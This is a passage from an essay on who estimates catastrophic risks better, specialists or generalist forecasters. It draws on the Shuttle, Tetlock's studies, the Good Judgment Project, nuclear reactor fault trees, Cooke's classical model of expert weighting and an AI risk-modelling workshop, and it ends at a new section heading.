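Estimates of the space shuttle's risk remained too low for some time after *Challenger*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a company that analysed the risk for NASA after the accident put it at 1 in 78, and then at 1 in 248 once NASA had made improvements. *Shuttle Risk Progression* finds that the programme cut its risk by almost a factor of ten over its life, which would put even the last flights at around 1 in 100.

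The Shuttle is good evidence for asking the engineers who work on a machine before the managers who have promised to fly it. It is much weaker evidence against outsiders who count past failures, because some of them estimated the risk about as well as the engineers did, and NASA ignored both groups.

### How it fails and how often

The case for specialists is weakest on calibration. In the five-step example, the result depended on the 2% estimate for the hard step. A specialist who correctly judged that step to be hard, but said 10% when the true figure was 2%, would have produced an overall estimate of 0.625%, five times too high, and would have explained the mechanism equally well. Laboratory training teaches people where experiments go wrong, but it doesn't usually include estimating the chance of failure in advance and checking those estimates against the results.

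A figure like 2% also needs a denominator. If it means 2% per attempt, and an attacker can keep trying without running out of money or getting caught, the chance of at least one success in 35 independent attempts is about 51%, so the outsider's guess of 50% is about right. If it means 2% of all the people who might try, it is too low for the few who have already got through the earlier steps, because they are probably more capable than the rest. The specialist may never have had to think about which she meant.

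Olvera asked two specialists how many people in the United States have the resources to misuse viral genomes, and their answers differed by a factor of roughly a hundred or more. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research organisation, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities alone, and more with the private sector included. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70. Both worked as a good specialist should, starting with a large population and narrowing it by one technical requirement after another. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one laboratory step is and whether anybody would notice the work going on at night. Their disagreement is larger than the one the specialist settled in the five-step example.

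Experience could narrow the range of risk estimates if experts could check their judgments against results. Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that cybersecurity has a huge sample of successful and failed attacks, while there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. A security analyst who misjudges how often attackers get past a defence can find out within months. A virologist has watched thousands of experiments fail, but trained colleagues ran nearly all of them, openly and with good equipment, so she has to guess how the same work would go for someone in hiding.

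## The case that generalists judge as well or better

Elections, recessions and wars happen often enough to test specialists' forecasts of them. Starting in the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years asking professional analysts of politics and economics for probabilities and comparing their answers with the outcomes. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and much of the present confidence in generalists goes back to that book.

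According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, 284 experts had made more than 82,000 predictions when the study ended in 2003. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, put the number at about 28,000. Both counts probably refer to the same data. Experts typically rated the likelihood of three outcomes per question, such as inflation rising, falling or staying the same, so each answer could be counted as one prediction or three.

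### What Tetlock compared

Tetlock's experts answered some questions inside their own fields and some outside them, and he called those working outside their fields "dilettantes". *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that the main comparison was between these two groups, both of whom had doctorates. Specialists barely beat the dilettantes, and undergraduates did far worse than either. People often retell the result as a victory of amateurs over professionals, but the dilettantes were experts in other fields.

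Tetlock also found that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models outperformed everyone. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that knowledge stops improving forecasts at around the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*, and that a doctorate or professorship adds almost nothing beyond that.

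The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, reports in its summary of Tetlock's book that experts overpredicted rare events by more than the dilettantes did. If that carries over to pandemics and nuclear war, specialists' estimates are probably too high.

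Tetlock did find that experts' accuracy differed with how they thought. Those he called hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything and were much readier to call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many ideas and qualified their conclusions. Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes beat the rule of predicting more of the same, while hedgehogs lost to both. One reason is that foxes changed their minds more. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that after a surprise, foxes moved 59% of the distance required by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability), and hedgehogs only 19%. Virologists and professional forecasters can each be either type, so this finding favours a way of thinking rather than outsiders as such.

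The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, objects that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Tetlock left out questions that specialists would have found easy, and a guesser who picks from a short list of sensible outcomes looks better than one who has to think of the outcomes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. The study still supports a narrower finding, that well-informed people from neighbouring fields did nearly as well as specialists on political and economic questions that resolved within about five years. Nobody in the study had to judge whether a novice could grow a virus, and in very technical fields an outsider may not understand the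 question.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a four-year forecasting tournament among five university teams. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won by a wide margin every year. Its thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts on some 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012.

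Each volunteer needed a bachelor's degree and spent about two hours on tests of reasoning and political knowledge and another hour on training. At the end of each season, the project ranked the volunteers in each experimental group by accuracy and invited the top 2% to become superforecasters. With so many entrants, some would have reached the top by luck and done worse the following year. But *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate year after year, across hundreds of questions.

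The training taught volunteers to look for several base rates before considering the case itself. To estimate whether the Syrian president would lose power by the end of 2016, a trained forecaster might start with how often rulers fall during civil wars, then consider how often this ruler's family had survived a revolt, and only then turn to the week's news. The best forecasters also revised often, and how frequently people updated their forecasts predicted their accuracy better than anything else they did. They made fine distinctions, too. Rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest ten percentage points significantly reduced their accuracy, so the difference between 20% and 24% was informative.

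Volunteers who could share evidence and argue in teams did 23% better on average than those who worked alone, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Superforecasters worked in teams of 12 to 16 with other superforecasters.

The project then pooled the answers. Its algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and pushed the average towards 0 or 1 with the formula

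p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average and a is a number fitted to earlier seasons. The reason for the push is that each person holds only part of the evidence, so the group as a whole knows more than a plain average of its members conveys. With a = 1.5, the setting for ordinary teams in the last season, an average of 70% becomes 78%. The same setting turns an average of 1% into 0.1%. That may be right for questions about next month's summit, but nobody could have fitted it to catastrophes, and there it would cut the estimate tenfold.

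*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared crowds of superforecasters with ordinary crowds about three times as large on the 136 questions from the tournament's last season. The superforecasters' pooled forecasts were 21% more accurate. In the team polls, both crowds were about equally well calibrated after pooling, but the superforecasters were better at discrimination, that is, at giving clearly higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't. Discrimination can be measured only when some of the events happen. Most of the tournament's questions also resolved within a few months (the median was open for 82 days), so the results provide little direct evidence about the accuracy of estimates for 2100.

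### The claim about intelligence analysts

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. If true, this would seriously weaken the argument that outsiders can't judge some risks because they never see the classified information.

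The study usually cited for it came later. Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and his colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with the intelligence agencies' own forecasts on 139 questions between the autumn of 2013 and the early summer of 2014. The project's best method had 34.7% less error. But the analysts had forecast in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the probability. Mandel (2019) explains in a commentary in *Judgment and Decision Making* that this market ran on a classified network open only to American government analysts. The project collected its forecasts by survey, and its algorithm weighted and sharpened them as described above. Goldstein's group also picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

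So the 34.7% reflects differences in both the people and the methods of pooling their answers. The volunteers also had a prediction market, which allows a fairer comparison with the analysts' market. According to Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), the volunteers' advantage between the two markets was 10%, which was not statistically significant. Nobody seems to have tried the reverse, collecting the analysts' forecasts by survey and pooling them with the project's algorithm.

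The pool in the comparison also consisted mainly of ordinary volunteers, thousands of them, with a few dozen superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, concede in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that no data compare superforecasters directly with the analysts' market. They argue indirectly that a market of superforecasters did about as well in the fourth season as the algorithm, which had beaten the analysts in the third. That is suggestive, but it combines results from different years and different questions. They also note that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's article appeared, so his 30% may come from other data. Atanasov and colleagues still repeated the claim in 2024, writing that elite forecasters had been more accurate than analysts with classified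 information.

It is also unclear how well the market represents analysts' normal work. An earlier study had found it more accurate than the agencies' written reports, but the reports contained few explicit probabilities, so five outside analysts had to guess what numbers the writers would have given. Mandel reportedly observed that readers who were better forecasters also drew more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. The reports' apparent accuracy therefore depended a lot on who read them.

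The corrected results still support a more modest claim, that volunteers with an internet connection did about as well as analysts with secret information when both groups used the same kind of market. That is a problem for any argument that rests on classified knowledge. It is weaker evidence against specialists, because the analysts chose which questions to answer and outsiders don't know whether they kept to their subjects. An expert on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. In some cases, secret information clearly helped. American intelligence was warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from early December 2021, while users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, didn't put the probability above 50% until the middle of February.

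The Institute for Progress also describes a project in which experienced forecasters beat the average expert by 3% on 217 questions about infectious disease, while experts with forecasting experience beat both. Any general advantage forecasters have over specialists is probably much nearer 3% than 30%.

### Motives and self-selection

Even if generalists are no better at forecasting, they may be less biased about a particular danger. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that experts have career incentives to exaggerate the importance of what they know, so specialists in nuclear proliferation would tend to see a high risk of it. Specialists are more likely to receive grants, invitations and government posts when people take the danger they study seriously. But Tetlock and colleagues add that prudent experts know the risks of raising false alarms, and the proliferation specialists outperformed the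 generalists in the team's long-range data.

Specialists can also have an incentive to understate risk. Rocketdyne's engineers had a product to defend when they estimated the chance of an engine failure on the Space Shuttle, and a company that builds AI models has reason to play down what people could do with them. Generalists have reputations to protect too, and a forecaster who puts extinction at 0.01% will never face an embarrassing correction.

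Self-selection can raise a field's risk estimates even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 biology students put the chance of an engineered pandemic at 0.1% and the other 100 put it at 5%. If 2% of the unworried students and 40% of the worried ones go into biosecurity, the field gets 18 unworried recruits and 40 worried ones. Their median estimate is 5%, fifty times the median among the students, before any of them has learned anything about the field. An outside observer could easily mistake this for the effect of expertise. Self-selection may also have affected the expert estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, since many of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups.

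This doesn't show that the worried students are wrong, since they may have read more. The sorting also affects generalists, because a forecaster who comes to believe that a catastrophe is likely may well leave forecasting to work on preventing it, which lowers the average estimate among those who stay.

Generalists have one practical advantage, which is that their scores are public. A minister choosing a virologist has to rely on degrees and job titles, which are a poor guide to who forecasts well. The Institute for Progress points out that the choice may therefore be between the best forecaster and an average expert, even if the best expert would beat them both. To rely on the scores for catastrophes, the minister has to assume that skill at short-range questions carries over. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book offers some support for this, since the people who did better on short-range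 questions also did better outside their own fields and on longer-range questions, though these looked only a few years ahead.

### Questions that belong to no field

No profession studies whether the last survivors of a catastrophe would rebuild. Some therefore argue that specialists who estimate the probability of extinction are working outside their expertise without forecasting training, so a trained generalist's estimate should be at least as good. This follows only if the training helps with such questions. Superforecasters start with base rates, which don't help with human extinction. They may still be better than virologists at distinguishing "most people die" from "everyone dies", and at keeping their probabilities consistent with each other.

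Consistency matters most when somebody has to compare risks. Suppose specialists in ten different dangers each put the chance that their danger will cause a global catastrophe this century at 15%. Each estimate might look reasonable to the specialist who made it. But if the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, which few of the ten would accept. The specialists can't see this problem from their own estimates alone. Someone who looks at all ten can, though she can't tell from the arithmetic which ones to lower.

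A generalist can check whether specialists in different fields mean the same thing by their risk estimates. A cybersecurity expert who sees attacks every day may call a 5% risk low, while an asteroid astronomer would find it alarming. Anyone who divides a budget between cybersecurity and asteroid defense needs a common scale, which neither expert has a reason to build.

### Eighty quiet years

How a generalist gets a number for an event that has never happened is easiest to see with nuclear war. The standard tool is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised. If an event has occurred in s of the past n years, the estimate for next year is

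(s + 1) / (n + 2)

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. By August 2025 that made 80 years without an event, so s is 0, n is 80, and the estimate is 1/82, or about 1.2% a year. The rule adds two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. This keeps the estimate above zero, because 80 years without an event is not enough to conclude that the risk is zero.

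If the risk stayed at 1 in 82 every year, the chance of at least one nuclear attack in the next century would be 1 − (81/82)¹⁰⁰, or about 71%. But each further year without an attack lowers the rule's estimate, and allowing for this reduces the chance to 100/181, or about 55%. People without practice in probability often make mistakes when they extend a yearly risk to a longer period. Tetlock and colleagues describe the two usual mistakes with a risk of 1% a year. Some people add up the years and get 100% for the century, and others average them and get 1%. The right answer is 63.4%.

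A starting estimate of 1 in 82 for nuclear war is defensible, but it uses no knowledge of missiles or diplomacy, and it leaves out near misses and the increase from one nuclear power to nine. The formula gives the same 1 in 82 for anything that hasn't happened in 80 years. A person who picks a longer record for asteroids and a shorter one for AI is using judgement, and the choice of record affects the answer more than the formula does.

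The rule misleads badly when technology changes the danger. Nobody has started an epidemic with an engineered virus in the past 80 years either, but for the first few decades nobody could have. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of people able to do it doubles every five years and that the yearly risk grows in proportion. The risk in 2020 was then half the risk in 2025, the risk in 2015 was a quarter of it, and the risk in 1950 was almost zero. The 80 years without such an epidemic therefore count as only about 6.7 years at today's level of risk. Using 6.7 in the rule instead of 80 changes the estimate from 1 in 82 a year to 1/8.7, or roughly 1 in 9.

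The 1 in 9 estimate isn't credible either, because it includes so little real evidence that most of the answer comes from the two imaginary years. The quiet record is very weak evidence about next year, in either direction, so somebody has to look at the danger itself. Good forecasters know this, and the Good Judgment Project's training taught forecasters to start with base rates. But it takes people who know laboratories and public health to judge whether the doubling time is five years or fifty, and whether better vaccines cancel out the growth in danger.

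### Existential risk as a specialism of its own

Some researchers would argue that extinction does have its own field. In the past two decades the study of existential risk has acquired research centres, textbooks and a technical vocabulary, and on this view its specialists are Bostrom, Ord and the people who worked out how disasters grow and end. The view has some merit, since someone who has spent ten years studying how a failure in one system spreads to others has thought harder about the last stages of a catastrophe than a virologist or superforecaster has. But although the field's members can learn from near misses and smaller disasters, no forecast of extinction has ever reached its date, so nobody can use scores to tell which of them are the better forecasters.

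Cremer and Kemp, who work in the field, argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that its methods are not yet fit for purpose and may even increase the harm. They say the field needs precise definitions, better tools for assessing risk, room for people with different values, and a way to account for the dangers of exceptional measures taken in the name of preventing a catastrophe. In the version published as a book chapter (2024), they say that one outlook, the "techno-utopian approach", dominates the field. It defines an existential risk by the loss of an enormous amount of future value, and takes its idea of value from utilitarianism (which judges actions by the total good they produce), transhumanism (which hopes to improve human beings through technology) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future). Most people hold none of these views, and Cremer and Kemp think it undemocratic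 for so small a group to speak for humanity, especially when its outlook suits the elites who are helping to create the risks.

A forecaster's ethics matter more for some questions than for others. Everybody agrees on what human extinction means, so her ethics needn't affect her estimate of it. But Ord's 1 in 10 for AI covers the loss of humanity's long-term potential, and whether a peaceful world that never leaves Earth has lost its potential depends on what one hopes for. His table mixes a forecast with a moral view, and a reader who rejects the moral view can't easily separate the forecast from it.

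A narrow outlook can also hurt accuracy directly. Averaging a group's answers works because different people make different mistakes, and Atanasov and colleagues note that it helps less when those mistakes are correlated. Averaging 100 people's answers cuts the variance of the error to a hundredth of one person's if their errors are independent, but only to about half if any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the second case, adding another thousand people barely helps. A field whose members read the same books and met at the same conferences is likely to be closer to the second case.

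The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were not representative of humanity either. More than 80% were men, their average age was 36, and all had degrees. Superforecasters also leaned towards a secular view of the world. Their similarity probably did little harm on questions about elections and treaties, where their scores would have exposed a shared blind spot, but there are no such scores for forecasts of extinction.

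## The case for dividing the work between them

Supporters of dividing the work think the argument over who assesses risk better is poorly framed because it treats several jobs as one. Virologists and forecasters compete only if one person has to produce the whole estimate, and in some industries nobody does. An engineer supplies the rate at which a pump fails to start, a risk analyst works out how that failure affects the rest of the plant, and neither gives a probability of disaster based on their own judgment alone.

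Proponents of dividing the work argue that specialists should trace the pathways from hazard to harm and judge the steps they know. Risk analysts should build the model, write the questions, run the elicitation, train the specialists to express doubt as a probability, and check that the answers fit together. An analyst doesn't need to know virology, but she must notice when a virologist gives a 2% probability per attempt and an epidemiologist gives 10% per year. The nuclear industry has divided the work this way for about fifty years, and its first attempt, which went badly, offers lessons.

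### Trees for a reactor

In the early 1970s the American government wanted to know how likely a nuclear reactor's core was to melt, which had never happened at a commercial reactor in the country. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and some 60 people from government, universities and laboratories spent three years and about $4 million on the question. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

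The team combined event trees with fault trees. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation. The event tree branches at each safety system that should respond. If the emergency cooling works, that branch ends safely. If it fails, the fuel melts, and further branches cover whether the containment building holds and where the wind carries the radioactivity.

The analyst draws a fault tree to find out how often the emergency cooling fails. Suppose the system has two pumps and one valve. The water stops if both pumps fail, so she multiplies their probabilities. A stuck valve stops the water by itself, so she adds its probability. If each pump fails 5% of the time and the valve 0.5%, the system fails 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.75% of the time. The chance of a core melt by this route is 0.75% of 1 in 1,000, or about 1 in 133,000 a year.

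An engineer who maintains pumps can estimate the 5% from experience. She has no experience that would let her estimate the 1 in 133,000, and the method doesn't require her to. The people who judged individual steps for Rasmussen were mostly engineers who knew the type of event they were judging, and none of them gave a personal probability for a core melt.

Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities is valid only if the pumps fail for unrelated reasons. If careless repairs also disable both pumps 1% of the time, the cooling system's chance of failure more than doubles, to about 1.7%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A pump specialist is unlikely to spot it, because it comes from how the parts are connected and who maintains them.

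Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980. The executive summary put the yearly chance of a reactor accident that killed 1,000 or more people at one in a million, about the same as for a meteor strike on an American population centre. The team admitted it couldn't prove it had found every accident sequence, but thought it unlikely that it had missed an important one.

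### What the reviewers objected to

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged that the trees were a sound method but that the team had used them poorly. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error, a factor of five in either direction, was too small. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed when the interviewer asked whether the findings might be right with no way of measuring whether they were.

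Their worst example was a common-cause failure. Operators shut a reactor down by driving control rods into its core, and tests suggested that a single rod failed about once in 10,000 tries. The team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would fail together. If the rods fail independently, the chance is 10⁻⁴ cubed, or one in a trillion. If all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does, it is one in a million. The team treated these as the lowest and highest plausible values and took their geometric mean, one in a billion.

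Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this calculation "boggles the mind". The low figure was absurd because it assumed that the rods were independent, which nobody believed, and an ordinary average of the same two numbers would have given an answer 500 times higher. NRC staff later worked from operating records instead, including a test at a German reactor in which the whole shutdown system turned out not to work. Their estimate of the chance that the system would fail when needed was four or five times the team's.

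That mistake was in the analysts' part of the work. The reviewers defended the engineers' judgements about individual steps as necessary and reasonable, comparing them with the betting odds at a racecourse, which match results very well over many races because the people who set them have seen a great many horses run. The reviewers made an exception for events that nobody had experienced, such as the steel vessel around a reactor's core bursting. Dividing the work therefore doesn't protect an assessment from bad statistics, but it does make them easier to find, because a physicist who had never repaired a control rod could follow the analysts' calculation and see what was wrong with it.

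Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress the commission's response. The commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the overall estimate of risk as reliable. But they wanted the method used more, mainly to compare one design or accident sequence with another. Analysts had already used the trees this way to trace the largest contribution to core melts in one type of reactor to a problem with check valves, which plants had dealt with by the time of the review. Fixing the valves did not require an accurate estimate of overall risk.

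Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a small leak, the operators made mistakes, and part of the core melted. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, writes that the accident rescued the method, because Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and operator error as important causes of a meltdown.

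The accident gave less support to the team's estimate of total risk. Reactors of this kind had run for several hundred reactor-years by then. Over 500 reactor-years, a risk of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year gives only a 2.5% chance of a core melting. The electricity industry's research institute had replied to Lewis, in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, that the figures probably overstated the risk and at worst understated it by a factor of less than four. Even a risk four times higher gives only about a 10% chance of a meltdown in that time. One accident can't settle the matter, but it makes the industry's view hard to defend.

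Wellock also describes a motive behind the confident summary. The Atomic Energy Commission, which began the study, both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and some of its officials wanted to prove that reactors were safe. The method became more useful once the NRC no longer needed it to prove this. By 1982 the agency was using it in licensing reviews and to set priorities for inspections and research. The Department of Homeland Security later used event trees to compare bioterrorism threats.

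### Test questions for experts

When specialists disagree about a step, the analyst has to decide how to combine their judgments. A plain average treats them as equally good judges. In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues proposed an alternative, the classical model, which weights each expert by how well she answers questions whose answers the analyst already has or will soon get.

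In the method Colson and Cooke (2018) describe in *Expert Elicitation*, each expert gives three figures for every quantity: a low one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The test questions must come from her own field, and she must not be able to look up the answers. General-knowledge questions don't work because experts do no better on them than anyone else, and their scores don't predict how well they will judge matters in their own field.

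An analyst might ask two engineers how long the power would stay off after a cyberattack on a regional grid. First, they answer ten test questions about past outages, taken from unpublished records. For each question they give a low, a middle and a high estimate, which divide the possible answers into four bands. If an engineer judges her own uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into the bands, from lowest to highest. The first engineer's ten true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1, which is as close as ten questions allow. The second engineer's fall 3, 2, 3 and 2, so half of them lie outside her low-to-high ranges, which should miss only one in ten.

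The analyst then calculates

r = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of test questions, sᵢ the share of true answers in band i, and pᵢ the share that should be there. A perfect match gives zero. The first engineer gets 0.89 and the second 10.6. The accuracy score is the probability that a good judge would get a value at least that high through bad luck, which the analyst reads from a standard statistical distribution (chi-square with three degrees of freedom). It is 0.83 for the first engineer and 0.014 for the second.

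An expert who says that an outage will last between an hour and a century is hardly ever wrong, so each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Suppose the second engineer gave much narrower ranges and has an information score of 1.5, while the first has 0.5. The analyst multiplies each engineer's accuracy score by their information score, which gives 0.415 for the first and 0.021 for the second, and weights them in proportion, about 95% to 5%. The second engineer's higher information score doesn't make up for the low accuracy score, because accuracy scores usually differ between experts by far more than information scores do.

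On the question the analyst cares about, the first engineer gives a 5% chance that the power stays off for more than 30 days, and the second gives 50%. The plain average is 27.5%, and the weighted average is about 7%. In practice the model also gives no weight to anyone below a minimum accuracy score, so the second engineer might be excluded, which would leave the answer at 5%.

The weights can be just as lopsided on real panels. When nine experts estimated what invasive species brought by ships had cost the Great Lakes, the model gave one expert 65% of the weight, another 35%, and the other seven none. This barely changed the typical estimates but narrowed the ranges.

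Volcanologists, public health officials and investment banks have all used the method, and in 2017 the US National Academies recommended it for estimating the cost of carbon emissions. Specialists often score poorly on it. Across 33 panels between 2006 and March 2015, only 87 experts had accuracy scores above 0.05, and 233 scored below. Asking experts which colleagues to trust doesn't help much, because they tend to rate each other by publications and years of experience, which don't correlate with performance.

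Most panels contained at least one accurate expert, and the test identified them. When researchers set the weights using some of the test questions and checked them against the rest, the weighted answers beat plain averages in 26 of the 33 panels. This is good evidence, though it comes from people with a stake in the method. It covers only the test questions, because Colson and Cooke had no true answers for the questions the panels met to address.

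Ten questions also make a crude test. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) compares two imaginary experts who give identical ranges, except that one gets the middle figure exactly right on four questions. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because an exact hit counts as falling in the band below the middle figure. Hanea and Nane advise against giving much weight to differences between scores when both are above 0.05.

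For catastrophic risks, the harder problem is finding the test questions. Hanea and Nane want them to match the real questions in subject and form, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. Where a subject has no data, analysts take test questions from a related one. To estimate how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently infected, researchers tested their experts on other pairings of parasite and oyster. An analyst studying the laboratory stage of a biological attack could similarly test experts on unpublished results showing how often trainees complete a difficult procedure.

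An analyst would struggle to write calibration questions for the decision to attack. Colson and Cooke pass on a warning that expertise in prediction may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. The classical model therefore suits some steps of an attack much better than others. On the steps it suits, it could also settle much of the dispute between specialists and generalists, if an analyst gave a forecaster the same ten questions as the specialists and compared their scores.

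### A workshop on AI risk

People who model the risks of AI have only begun to work out who should do what. Jackson and colleagues gathered 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance, and wrote up their discussion in 2026. The participants considered getting the numbers in a risk model from specialists in the threat, forecasters, or language models playing the part of experts, and they disagreed about using language models.

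The participants rated specialists as the most valid source, but scarce. They most wanted specialists who also understand how AI is developing, and these are rarer still. A microbiologist who last tried a chatbot two years ago, for example, can't say how much a current one would help a novice. The participants thought meaningful estimates needed both kinds of knowledge, though Jackson and colleagues expect practical familiarity with AI to spread. Until it does, an analyst has to bring the two kinds of expert together and get each to understand the other's question.

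Participants accepted that good forecasters can compete with specialists on some estimates, but doubted that this extends to new and highly technical questions, such as the probability that a particular ability in a language model gives an attacker meaningful help with one step of a cyberattack. Forecasters normally start from a base rate, and this question doesn't have one. Jackson and colleagues leave the matter open and list the use of superforecasters among the research priorities.

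Some participants also wanted AI developers to build at least a basic risk model of their own systems, which outside evaluators could then test and extend with independent information. They did not want the same organisation to sell services to a developer and later audit it. The Atomic Energy Commission's part in Rasmussen's study is a fair argument for that rule.

Some also supported publishing the general structure of a risk model while sharing sensitive details only with trusted bodies. Outsiders could then at least check the model's logic, which would make estimates based on secret information easier to trust.

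Most participants expected to need several models of the same danger, just as climate scientists use several models. Two models may give very different estimates of expected damage and still point to the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most. Some participants liked the idea of an international body, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that would compare independent models and report on them. They knew, though, that governments have pressed the panel towards cautious conclusions and that AI companies would have similar reasons to put pressure on a new body.

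These are the opinions of 22 people, many of whom work on risk models and could be expected to favour them. Nobody at the workshop tested whether a mixed team produces more accurate estimates than a specialist or a forecaster alone.

### One question or fifty

Dividing the work usually means breaking the risk into steps, which some AI safety researchers think is a mistake. An analyst could instead show cybersecurity experts a new language model, tell them everything known about it, and ask how much damage they expect it to cause in a year.

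The best argument for asking an expert directly for the total is that multiplying separate estimates ignores how the factors affect each other. A typical model of cybercrime multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success, as though these were independent. But if attacks become very profitable, more people will attempt them. As losses grow, companies spend more on defence, and their own engineers use the same AI to find flaws before attackers do. Any of these effects could change the total more than careful work on a single step of an intrusion. An expert who estimates the total can allow for them, at least roughly.

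Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also give a badly wrong answer if the steps are correlated. Suppose an attack has four steps and half of all attackers can manage each one. If the steps are independent, 6.25% of attackers complete all four, but if the same half can do every step, 50% do. AI is likely to make the steps more correlated, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. An analyst can in principle estimate these correlations too, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs of parameters.

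The critics also distrust the agreement that modellers get by asking narrow questions. If panel members agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. The analyst settles that question for them by choosing the model, which hides their disagreement.

The modellers' best reply is that nobody can examine a total without the steps behind it. Two experts may both expect $1 billion of damage a year but have different attacks in mind. Experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, and broad questions leave more room for this. Dividing the estimate into steps lets the analyst see where experts disagree and lets a company see which safeguard would remove the most risk. Experts also tend to find narrow questions easier to reason about. A few studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that breaking up a question improves the answers,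 though nobody knows whether that holds for the misuse of AI.

Neither argument refutes the other, partly because the two sides want the number for different purposes. An official deciding whether a company may release a model needs the total, while an engineer choosing between two safeguards needs the breakdown. The NRC made a similar distinction in 1979, when it kept using fault and event trees for comparisons but stopped trusting the overall figure.

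Once an analyst has assembled a panel, though, she can easily ask for estimates of both the individual steps and the total. If the steps multiply out to $200 million a year but most members say $2 billion when asked directly, they probably believe something that the model leaves out, and she can ask them what it is. The critics would accept much of this, since they also want experts to explain their totals, but they object to automatically making the model's answer the official one.

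### The European rules on assessors

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to modelling and estimating each systemic risk. The rule on modelling calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and according to Jackson and colleagues there is no consensus on what they are. A company could apparently satisfy the rule with fault trees, a Bayesian network or another method.

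The Code is more specific about the people who test the AI models. A company's evaluation team has to combine technical knowledge of AI with knowledge of the risk in question. The workshop found this combination rare, but the Code lets a company assemble it from several people. Signs of sufficient expertise under the Code include a doctorate or recognised publications relevant to the risk, the design of a widely used evaluation, and three years of work in a relevant field.

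Signatories must also bring in qualified independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

None of these qualifications involves a record of accurate estimates. A biologist with a doctorate would qualify even if her ranges missed the true value half the time, and Cooke's panels suggest that many experts miss that often. A forecaster with an excellent record but no background in AI, biology or computer security would not qualify, although a company could still ask her to help with the probabilities.

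## The case that neither group's probabilities can be trusted

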